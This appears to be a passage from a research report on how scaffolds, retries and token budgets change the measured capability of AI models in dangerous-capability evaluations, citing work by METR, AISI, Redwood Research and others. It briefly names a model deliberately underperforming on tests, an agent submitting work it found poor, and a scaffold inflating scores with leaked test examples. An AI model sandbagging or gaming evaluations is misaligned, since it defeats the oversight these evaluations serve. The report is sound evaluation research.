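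*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes a similar limit for GPT-5 on a set of very difficult math problems. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, but the last doubling, from 16 runs to 32, added only 1.5 points. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten of the unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

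Even 132 failures don't show that a problem is impossible. Epoch AI points out that if a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in 1,000 tries and needs 709 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once. A different scaffold may also succeed where more attempts wouldn't. ChatGPT agent, the only system in Epoch AI's collection with web search, solved 14 problems that none of the others had solved. It was a different product as well as a different scaffold, so the model may explain some of the difference, but Epoch AI thinks web search is the likely explanation.

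An unreliable checker also limits what a scaffold can achieve. Iyengar proves that when a scaffold picks at random among the answers its checker accepts, its success rate levels off, as attempts increase, at the share of those answers that are correct. With enough attempts, the same small model produced at least one right answer to 98% of the math problems, but its most common answer was right on only about 43%. Adding more checkers may not help much, since a third of the wrong answers in one set fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Choosing among attempts also can't remove a mistake they all share, so the scaffold in *VeriHarness* (2026) challenges the points the attempts agree on and then revises the answer.

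How well an attempt can be checked depends on the kind of danger. In hacking, the attacker can often tell whether an attempt worked, because they either get the file or don't. XBOW has validators that confirm each exploit, though de Moor and Ziegler admit that GPT-5 sometimes produced attacks that a validator wrongly accepted. Checking instructions for growing a pathogen requires laboratory work, which takes time and materials, so a novice who gets 20 different protocols from a model may be unable to pick out the good one. Repeated attempts therefore seem to be a bigger worry for cyber thresholds than for biological ones. Even in hacking, the formula overestimates the chance of success when the target is a live company, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

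The last row of the table uses a formula from *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), which covers agents that keep their failed attempts in the context. A scaffold can instead start each attempt with an empty history, but then the model also loses any useful information from the failed attempts.

### Longer runs

A model can fail a task it was in the middle of completing because it reaches the token budget that testers set. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out that a fixed budget runs out first on the longest tasks. One of its cyber ranges would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the models AISI tested needed budgets above 10 million tokens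 to solve about 8% of its cyber tasks, and that some tasks took 50 million.

A bigger token budget doesn't help a model that stops before using up the one it has. On a set of difficult scientific programming tasks in *ScienceIDE* (2026), a Qwen model ran out of budget in 37% of its attempts, but Claude Haiku never did, and its failed attempts lasted less than eight minutes on average. A bigger budget might help Qwen. Haiku would need a scaffold that made it continue, and even that might not be enough. In *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that work out what a compiled program does, OpenAI's Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, and settings that made it persist turned only 10% to 15% of these into successes. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge did the same for 14% of an Opus model's failures. The agents could usually work out the general structure of a program but not the details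 they needed to finish.

A tester can learn a lot from how the runs ended. If most of the failed runs used up their budget, the score probably understates the model's capability. If the model stopped early and encouraging it to continue made little difference, a customer is less likely to get a surprising result just by spending more.

### What a finding of "below the threshold" asserts

A developer might conclude from a test that its model can't break into a well-defended network. For safety, that conclusion has to hold for every scaffold that the people the developer is worried about could use. The test covers only one or a few scaffolds, run a limited number of times on practice networks, so the model's failure there doesn't establish the conclusion without further premises.

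Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is the clearest account of how testers might supply them. Redwood, an AI safety research group, calls the method human-bounding elicitation. A team of testers stands in for the human adversary and tries to get the dangerous result from the model, and if the team is at least as capable as the adversary, its best result is an upper bound on the adversary's. For a finding of "below the threshold" to follow from a failed test, roughly five things have to be true:

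1. The developer has a particular adversary in mind, with a known level of skill, money and time. AISI, in its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, distinguishes malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources.
2. The testers match or exceed the adversary in each of these respects, and have every scaffold that the adversary could get.
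3. A model that fails the practice tasks would also fail at the real harm.
4. The failures reflect what the model can do. They don't come from a bug, a refusal or deliberate underperformance, and the testers made enough attempts to see a rare success.
5. The scaffolds available to the adversary don't improve much before the next test.

Each of these premises can fail separately. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview didn't complete an AISI range that ends in an attack on industrial equipment, but AISI cautioned that this didn't show the model was bad at such attacks, because it got stuck earlier, in the office network. The fourth premise depends partly on arithmetic. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 55% chance of failing 30 attempts in a row, but an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

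The second premise depends most on judgement, and METR's guidelines suggest testing it afterwards by having another team try to improve on the testers' score. Developers could do this before release by paying an outside group to beat their scaffold. If the group succeeds easily, the developer will know the premise was wrong in time to act on it.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability. AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, argues in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this defeats the purpose of testing, which is to find an upper bound. It says a developer can get an upper bound by adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would yield, and criticizes the framework for not mentioning one. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account,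 but outsiders can't tell how much allowance it makes or whether the allowance has ever changed a decision.

The criticism is logically correct. The best reply is that a single score can be a lower bound for one group and an upper bound for another. OpenAI's testers may have found less capability in a model than all the world's security firms will over the next two years, but more than a given criminal group could this month. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who work alone. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. If the team can't get a usable weapon design out of the model, it is reasonable to conclude that the terrorists can't either.

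This reply works well for OpenAI's High threshold in biology, which concerns novices, because the company's testers have more expertise than a novice and a version of the model that almost never refuses. But the reply depends on a more precise threshold than OpenAI gives. AI Lab Watch points out that the threshold doesn't specify whether the model has to help 0.01% of novices or all of them. A team can stand in for a typical novice fairly easily, but matching the most talented one in ten thousand is much harder.

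Customers weaken the reply because there are many of them and they have a lot of time. If any one team has a 2% chance of finding a scaffold that brings out a certain capability, the developer's team has a 98% chance of missing it, but there is also a 98% chance that at least one of 200 customers trying independently will find it. In practice, customers copy one another, so they amount to fewer than 200 independent tries, but copying also spreads a good scaffold once someone has found it. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have repeatedly brought out hidden capabilities in models, sometimes long after release.

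Redwood concedes that no developer can build a team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. But it argues that testers can read the same published work as the adversary, so they stay ahead of a lone terrorist even when outsiders invent the best methods. That is true on the day of the test. Once a customer publishes a better scaffold, though, the argument no longer holds for the developer's old result, because the team that produced it didn't have that scaffold.

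How much this matters depends on what customers are trying to do. Hardly any of them are working on weapons, so their scaffolds will improve a model's help with weapons only as a side effect, such as by improving its laboratory planning in general. In cyber, legitimate customers work on nearly the same thing as attackers. A security firm wants an agent that can find and exploit holes in well-defended systems without human help, which is very close to the wording of OpenAI's thresholds. A stand-in team can therefore provide fairly strong evidence that a model doesn't help novices with biology, at least until scaffolds improve, but only weak evidence that a model can't automate cyberattacks, because hundreds of firms are paying skilled people to build agents that do nearly the same thing.

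Redwood proposes repeating the tests as scaffolds improve. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can add safeguards when a new test goes badly. A developer that has published the weights can't do this, so its initial judgement has to be right for every scaffold that anyone builds later.

### Gains that training absorbs

Some gains from a scaffold disappear with further training. Developers train models on agent tasks by having them attempt the tasks in a scaffold and rewarding successful runs. A model that runs a library's tests before finishing will succeed more often, so training strengthens the habit. After enough training, the model in the calendar example would run the tests without prompting, and the test runner in the second scaffold would add nothing.

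Newer models may gain less from elaborate scaffolds, possibly because of how they were trained. On the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, Hu and colleagues found that one elaborate scaffold's lead over the bare one shrank by more than half from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet. They suggest that models may have been trained specifically on this style of task, though leaderboard entries aren't controlled experiments and the newer model may just have been more capable. De Moor and Ziegler found that GPT-5 could write long, correct sequences of commands that both explored a system and attacked it, and they also thought this was probably due to training. Retrying may help less as well. In the *ScienceIDE* tests, Gemini had a mix of successes and failures in its first three attempts on 33 of 85 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only eight.

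Training can also tie a model to one scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* cites an experiment in which further training a model through Qwen Code, its developer's own scaffold, raised its score by 0.6 points, while training it through Codex raised it by 22.6 points. One likely explanation is that the model had already learned to work in Qwen Code and had much more to learn about Codex. If so, a first-party agent may be a better test of such a model than a more capable but unfamiliar third-party agent. An outsider who can fine-tune the model could remove much of the first-party agent's advantage.

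Absorption is less reassuring for the difficult tasks that matter most to thresholds. On ProgramBench, where the agent writes a whole program, Hu and colleagues found the reverse of the leaderboard pattern. An elaborate scaffold consistently helped only the newest models, apparently because weaker ones couldn't use it. Gains from scaffolding may therefore disappear on familiar tasks while growing on tasks that models have only recently become able to attempt. Tests of dangerous capabilities contain many tasks of the second kind.

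Training can teach a model to plan, check its work and persist, but it can't give the model other things that a scaffold can, such as a customer's source code, a live internet connection or another 50 million tokens. Training the next model also doesn't change the one already on sale, which customers will keep putting into new scaffolds until the developer withdraws it.

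## Controlled comparisons of scaffolds on the same model

The direct way to measure how much a scaffold adds is to run the same model on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds. Researchers have done this several times, with results ranging from no detectable difference to a gap of 28 percentage points. Differences in tasks and tools explain much of that range.

### Training against scaffolding

To estimate roughly how large a safety margin evaluators should leave, METR in 2024 collected 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a broken server, writing a small web service, answering questions that require web research and making rough numerical estimates. Each run got 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would use. METR ran several versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, a loop that could run Bash and Python code.

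The earliest version, trained only to predict text, completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version completed 30%. The difference came from OpenAI's post-training, which teaches a text predictor to follow instructions and use tools. METR kept the June version and improved its scaffold, adding tools for editing files, browsing the web and viewing images. The new scaffold also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. The score rose to 38%, but the margin of error was about six points on each figure, so this last gain wasn't statistically significant. Some of it also came from the extra training given to the copy that rated the actions, which isn't scaffolding in the strict sense.

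METR also tested the same model with two public agents of the time, AutoGPT and a ReAct agent built with the LangChain toolkit. Both did noticeably worse than the basic loop. METR had already replaced the LangChain agent's command-line tools with its own because the agent performed very poorly with the original tools. Slightly different prompting or tools can therefore make a model look weaker than it is, and a developer that uses a well-known public agent may measure less capability than it would with a basic loop.

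METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise a model's capability dramatically once the developer has trained it competently for agent work. It said its estimates could be wrong in either direction. It had favored tasks that agents of that generation could partly do, which exaggerates the differences between them, and it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained version. On the other hand, it had no access to the model's weights and left several obvious techniques untried. The tasks also weren't especially dangerous, and OpenAI had probably put more effort into ordinary assistant work than into, say, network attacks, so easy improvements might remain in the areas that safety frameworks cover.

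### Commercial agents against plain loops

Codex and Claude Code didn't exist in 2023, and their developers have since put a lot of work into them. Many people therefore doubted METR's later measurements, which mostly used its own simpler scaffolds. METR responded to these doubts in February 2026.

It measured time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the running record of these measurements, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so a two-hour time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster.

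METR usually uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before every step, several copies of the model propose actions, several more rate them, and the scaffold carries out only the best-rated action. Like ReAct, Codex is a fairly simple loop, but it has a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can start helper agents to search code or plan. Both commercial agents have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, and each developer optimized its agent for its own models.

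METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, with small changes to show the agent its remaining token budget and retry requests that timed out. METR read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial agents had done much worse than the earlier scaffolds, to check whether its own set-up was at fault. On some of these tasks, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR corrected those scores. It also searched the runs for cheating.

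Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks in a test. Suppose scaffold A solves six of ten tasks and scaffold B solves five, with three tasks that only A solves and two that only B solves. To draw one bootstrap sample, the tester picks a task at random ten times, putting each back before the next pick, so some tasks may repeat and others may be left out. The tester then compares the scaffolds on that sample. Over many samples, A is ahead about 59% of the time, B about 25%, and they tie in the rest, so a lead of one task in ten is weak evidence that A is better. METR's samples redraw whole families of related tasks, the tasks within them and the individual runs.

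A reliably better scaffold would win in at least 95% of the samples. Claude Code won in 50.7%, about what chance would produce. Codex won in 14.5%, so METR's own Triframe was ahead in about 85%. This result favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

These percentages show how often a scaffold came out ahead, not by how much. METR's estimates are imprecise. In a January 2026 update, it put Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. That range includes the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which matters less when two scaffolds are tested on the same tasks, but METR could still have missed a moderate gain. If Claude Code had lengthened the time horizon by half, the gain would equal about two and a half months of progress at the rate METR had measured since 2023, a doubling every 131 days.

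METR suspected that the commercial agents needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million and GPT-5 had 16 million in every scaffold. The results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code were still rising near the limit, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR repeated the measurement for only one of the two agents. The result also may not extend to much longer tasks, because 32 million tokens is close to the minimum that models needed to finish AISI's 20-hour cyber range.

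Another possible objection is that METR ran Codex with the ordinary GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI trained for coding. METR thought GPT-5-Codex might do better but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. An earlier test somewhat supports this, since METR saw no major improvement when it ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model of the same kind, in Codex. It had also seen none with two older Claude models in Claude Code. METR called its versions of the commercial agents "rough around the edges" and thought small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could make them moderately better.

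The transcripts help explain the result. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more work "if you want", though there was no user to answer. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited how many times it could query a function, it used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and check on the agent as it works. Its test had no user, so it left out some of what the products are designed for.

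METR also compared scaffolds incidentally when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, AISI's testing framework. It ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, and GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect. METR took this as reasonable evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. On a newer, larger set of tasks, GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each had almost the same time horizon in both systems.

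METR now chooses a scaffold for each model instead of relying on a fixed one. Before the main test, it tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and picks among ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and others. This is probably the right approach, because in preliminary measurements Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. A tester who used either scaffold for both models would have underestimated one of them.

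### Whether stronger models gain less

If a strong model can plan and correct itself, a more elaborate scaffold should help it less. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested this prediction and three others. Starace published the predictions and the method before collecting any data. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, and gave each model three attempts at each question in each scaffold.

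The first scaffold was an ordinary ReAct loop. In the second, a planner wrote the next steps, an actor carried them out with tools, and a rater either accepted the answer or sent it back. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools, and the same model then executed that plan from a fresh prompt. The five models were Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (in rising order of capability), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

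Starace predicted that, for at least one model, the best and worst scaffolds would score at least 10 points apart on Level 1. Haiku's gap was 23 points, so the prediction held. The results for the harder questions are below, with gaps calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model, Level 2 | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Planner, then executor | Gap, failed requests counted as wrong | Gap, failed requests left out |
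|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% | 20 points | 26 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 10 points | 22 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points | 6 points |

The last two columns differ because of a software fault. Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software development kit couldn't read, which caused 314 attempts to fail, mostly in the two structured scaffolds. Starace's main analysis counts those attempts as wrong answers and finds a 14-point gap for Opus. A second analysis excludes them and finds a 28-point gap, the figure in the paper's abstract. Excluding them assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the other attempts. That seems optimistic, because at least some of the errors came in runs whose history had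 grown so long that the software cut earlier web addresses from it, and long runs probably go with harder questions. The real gap for Opus is therefore probably between the two figures.

Starace had predicted smaller gaps for the strongest models. With failed requests excluded, the prediction held for the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It failed on the harder Level 2 questions, where Opus had the largest gap. A poor scaffold may waste more of a capable model's ability when the task is hard, or Opus may have had little room to improve on the easier questions, since it answered about 80% of them in any scaffold. Starace's data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Dangerous-capability tests are more like Level 2, because they consist largely of tasks at the edge of what a model can do.

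GPT-5.5 doesn't fit the pattern. It had the highest ReAct score on the harder questions and the smallest gap between its best and worst scaffolds, at 6 points. Even that gap may be noise, since the best and worst of three noisy scores almost always differ. None of its pairwise differences between scaffolds was statistically significant.

The study's comparison with ReAct is also flawed. Starace intended to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but ReAct kept its standard set, which had a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The 28-point difference for Opus therefore combines the effect of the tools with that of the planning and rating. This hardly matters to a customer, since the tools are part of the scaffold, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether planners and raters help. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, and only Haiku and Gemini performed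 significantly differently between them on the harder questions. Haiku scored 20 points higher with the rater, and Gemini scored 11 points higher without it.

The remaining predictions did poorly. Starace expected the planner-actor-rater design to beat ReAct only on the harder questions, but this pattern was clear only for Claude models. Starace also expected the planner-then-executor design to do better on questions with attached files. It did so in only one of ten combinations of model and level, and that result disappeared when failed requests were left out. Only 16 questions had suitable files, so this was a weak test.

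Starace also turned off extended reasoning for every model, contrary to the original plan, because its cost was hard to predict. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan probably adds less when the model already reasons at length before acting. The gaps might well be smaller with reasoning on, which is how most developers would run a capability test. The answers to these GAIA questions are also public, so models may have seen some of them in training.

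On the harder questions, ReAct used about 22 tool calls per attempt, while the structured scaffolds used 9 and 6. After a tool error, ReAct reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for the scaffold with the rater and 51% for the one with the plan.

### Scaffolds for one kind of task

METR and Starace tested scaffolds meant for many kinds of work, while customers often need an agent for one kind. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared general and specialized scaffolds as part of a project with 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks. They wrote a generalist scaffold that used the same prompts and tools on every benchmark and ran it against existing scaffolds for particular benchmarks. The specialized scaffold outperformed the generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent has to reproduce the results of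 published research, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

This suggests a gap that METR's comparison couldn't have revealed, because Claude Code and Codex are broad programming tools. A developer that tests for many dangers with one general scaffold would miss it too.

The best specialized scaffold depends on the model too. Kapoor and colleagues compared two agents, BrowserUse and SeeAct, on Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. Claude models did better in BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Setting a model to reason harder wasn't a dependable substitute for a good match, since accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons.

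Kapoor and colleagues found problems in the logs that weren't visible in the scores. On three benchmarks, agents had met an obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Some of these agents might have failed anyway, but many of the cases look like what METR calls spurious failures. The logs also showed that a scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, had inflated scores because its prompt included real test examples. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after they had paid for the runs, and they dropped the scaffold from their analysis. When a customer reports a big gain from a new scaffold, a developer should check for leaked test examples before concluding that it had underestimated the model.

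Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, later analyzed an expanded version of this data, with 29,923 runs, to find out how far a ranking of models depends on the scaffolds that produced it. They measure reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. In simplified notation, for one benchmark with n tasks and k scaffolds:

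R = M / (M + T/n + S/k + E/(n × k))

M is the variation in the models' underlying ability. T is the variation that arises because some tasks suit some models better than others, S is the corresponding variation for scaffolds, and E is what remains. Adding tasks shrinks T/n and E/(n × k) but doesn't change S/k, so R cannot exceed M / (M + S/k), however many tasks there are. If M and S are equal, this ceiling is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four.

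For Online Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. They also estimate how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the order of the models, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the plausible range for Online Mind2Web is almost 0 to 0.58. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which the ranking of agents stayed stable but their absolute scores were hard to predict.

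A stable ranking gives little reassurance to a developer judging whether a model has reached a threshold, because a threshold concerns how much that one model can do. A scaffold that raises every model's score by the same amount does not affect R, since it leaves the order unchanged. On CORE-Bench Hard, the specialized scaffold usually beat the generalist, yet scaffolds agreed well on which models were best. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on all of the benchmarks.

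They also found that scaffolds can change which tasks an agent solves without making it better overall. In their model of the data, there is an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. METR's comparison used other tasks, but agents using two scaffolds with the same average time horizon could also solve different tasks. When OpenAI rated GPT-5's cyber capability, it considered which attack scenarios a model had solved as well as how many. With a different scaffold, the model could have had the same average but solved a different scenario.

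### Longer and more dangerous tasks

None of these experiments tested scaffolds mainly on tasks that a safety framework would count as dangerous. METR's 2024 set had two hacking tasks, both from the easiest category of a public training site. The nine benchmarks in Kapoor and colleagues' project include no cybersecurity. METR's time-horizon tasks include some, but METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Someone attacking an unfamiliar company has no instructions and must first find out what systems the company runs.

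None of these experiments matched the effort that a security firm or a determined attacker could put into a scaffold. METR adapted the commercial agents only slightly, and Kapoor and colleagues took their specialized scaffolds from earlier work, some of it from 2024. Most of the experiments also ran without a human user. That is right for thresholds about fully autonomous attacks, but someone who uses a model to help with an attack can steer it as Claude Code's users do. A comparison without a user may miss much of what the product adds.

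METR's tasks have also become too short for the newest models. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To compare two scaffolds, a tester needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, because a model that completes nearly everything will score about the same in a good scaffold and a mediocre one. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a better scaffold had plenty of room to raise its score.

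METR's set contains 228 tasks, but only 31 take a human eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. Adding more long tasks is slow because somebody has to design and check each one, and ideally pay an expert to spend days on it. METR's finding about Claude Code and Codex therefore applies to models with time horizons of a few hours. METR expected the difference to be small for other recent models too, but it can't use its current tasks to confirm that for models with time horizons above 16 hours, which are the most likely to be near a threshold.

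Newer benchmarks use longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks with a median of 2,347 steps, such as rebuilding an entire software library or cloning a complete web application. Checks become more valuable as tasks get longer, so scaffold comparisons on such a benchmark could give quite different results from METR's. With only 20 tasks, though, a small difference between scaffolds would be hard to distinguish from chance.

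### The dispute over unused capability

AI safety researchers have argued in online forums about whether today's models contain a large amount of capability that nobody has yet brought out. Those who think so argue that when OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew most of what users would later get it to do, and that companies now move on to the next model before they have learned much about the current one. They expect people to know far better prompts, scaffolds and ways of combining models in three years. To bring out all of a model's capability now, they argue, a developer's testers would have to be as good as the engineers of several years from now, which they obviously aren't. If so, a model could be well past a threshold by the time a test shows that it has reached it.

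The other side asks for an example of a useful task that a current model fails at but could do at reasonable cost with a general scaffold. They say the failures they see in practice, such as getting lost in unfamiliar code, look like limits of reasoning. They also note that a detailed prompt for one task often contains much of the human's own thinking, so the model shouldn't get full credit for the result. And they argue that developers now train models for long periods on agent tasks, which brings out most of the capability that a scaffold would. On this view, unused capability has stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4.

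A fair reply is that failing to think of an example proves little, because three years ago people couldn't have listed today's techniques either. But the same reply would apply to any model at any time, so it isn't evidence of how large the unused capability is.

METR tested both Claude Code and Codex, but some critics, unaware of this, argued that its measurements understated what AI could do because it hadn't used them. The results are the best evidence for skeptics of large gains from scaffolds. If two heavily developed commercial agents can't clearly beat a plain loop at programming, a general scaffold probably wouldn't bring out much more programming ability in the models.

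Both sides largely accept that the evidence is weaker for work that developers train less on. Performance on messy tasks with no automatic score, such as running a small shop, may have much more room for improvement. Anthropic has said that missing tools and prompts very likely contributed to its model's poor results in one such experiment. Some skeptics propose making an upper estimate for these cases by assuming that, with better elicitation, the model could do the messy task as well as it does the tasks it trained on. A developer could use that estimate for a threshold judgement, but would often have to treat the model as more dangerous than its scores suggest. The developer would also need a way to compare the difficulty of, say, a laboratory procedure with that of a programming task.

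One way to test the disagreement is to give the best model from 18 months ago the best scaffold available now and see how close it comes to current models. METR's January 2026 update happens to include a rough version of this comparison. METR remeasured two old versions of GPT-4 on its new set of tasks and got time horizons of about three and a half minutes, compared with 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR wasn't trying to get the most out of GPT-4, and some of the tasks had changed, so a good scaffold might have done considerably better. But it would have needed to multiply the time horizon by about 60 to match GPT-5. On software tasks, at least, better scaffolds are very unlikely to make up for several generations of models. For a developer whose model is just below a threshold, though, a gain of 10 or 20 points from a better scaffold could still change the decision.

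## Benchmark gains made by outside agents after release

After a model goes on sale, outsiders sometimes report that a new scaffold has raised its score by 20 points or more. Most of these reports come from leaderboards, which publicly rank many combinations of model and scaffold by score. People enter a leaderboard to win it, so an entry is weaker evidence than a planned experiment, and some of the best-known entries changed the model along with the scaffold. The best-documented cases come from ARC Prize, a foundation that designs puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI. It reruns some outside entries on puzzles that it hasn't published.

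### ARC-AGI-2: one model in a refinement loop

Each task in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. ARC Prize bases its official scores on 120 "semi-private" tasks, which it keeps off the internet but has to send to developers' servers to test their models.

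In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) verified an entry from the company Poetiq, which had built a scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro. The model scored 31% alone, at $0.81 per task, and 54% in the scaffold, at $31 per task. ARC Prize classes the scaffold as a refinement loop, a method that *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the defining theme of that year. In a typical loop, the model proposes many candidate rules, often written as programs, and the scaffold tries each one on the example pairs. It sends the errors back to the model, which proposes better candidates until one reproduces every example. The examples serve as a built-in check, but a rule can fit all of them and still fail on the new grid.

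Poetiq reported a similar result for Claude Opus 4.5. The model scored 37.6% alone, at $2.20 per task, and about the same as the refined Gemini when run in Poetiq's scaffold, at roughly $60 per task. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* cites a later Poetiq report of 75% with GPT-5.2, whose official score is 52.9%. Neither outside score came from ARC Prize, and the 75% wasn't measured on the semi-private tasks, so part of the 22-point gain may reflect easier or more familiar puzzles.

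### Land's mixture of three models

On February 3, 2026, an independent researcher, Johan Land, took first place on the official ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with 72.9% at a cost of $38.99 per task. His system combines three models, so the result is not a same-model gain. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that the system generates up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle, of which GPT-5.2 supplies 21, Gemini 3 seven and Claude Opus 4.5 one. The models produce some candidates from the grids as text, some from a slightly distorted picture of the grids, and some by writing programs. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind all the candidates in one long prompt, and each picks the two answers it judges most likely to be correct.

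Alone, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%. (Land's abstract lists 54% for Gemini 3 Pro as a standalone model, but that is the score of Poetiq's entry.) Land's system beat its best component by 20 points. Nobody knows how much of this gain came from the scaffold and how much from mixing models, because a full run cost about $2,400 and Land didn't repeat it with parts removed. GPT-5.2 supplied most of the candidates and did all of the judging, which suggests that much of the gain came from the scaffold, but Opus 4.5 solved several puzzles that the other models didn't.

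Land's run on the public puzzles, which he scored himself, also shows that a scaffold can generate right answers and fail to select them. At least one candidate was right for 144 of the 167 test grids, but the full system solved 128, leaving 16 for which it had a right answer and did not choose it. Choosing the most common answers would have solved 120.

A customer can combine models from rival developers, and a developer that tests only its own model won't see how the combination performs. A model that is safely below a threshold on its own could still supply an ability that another company's model needs to reach it.

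### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to over 40%

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and gets no instructions, so it has to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning. Scores depend on how many moves it needs compared with a fairly good human player, and the formula squares the ratio. An agent that finishes a level in twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for it, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A scaffold that halves wasted moves can therefore multiply the score several times, so a large gain in score doesn't mean an equally large gain in levels completed.

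ARC Prize originally gave every model on the official leaderboard the same short prompt and no tools. The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of people who write scaffolds for the benchmark's games. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

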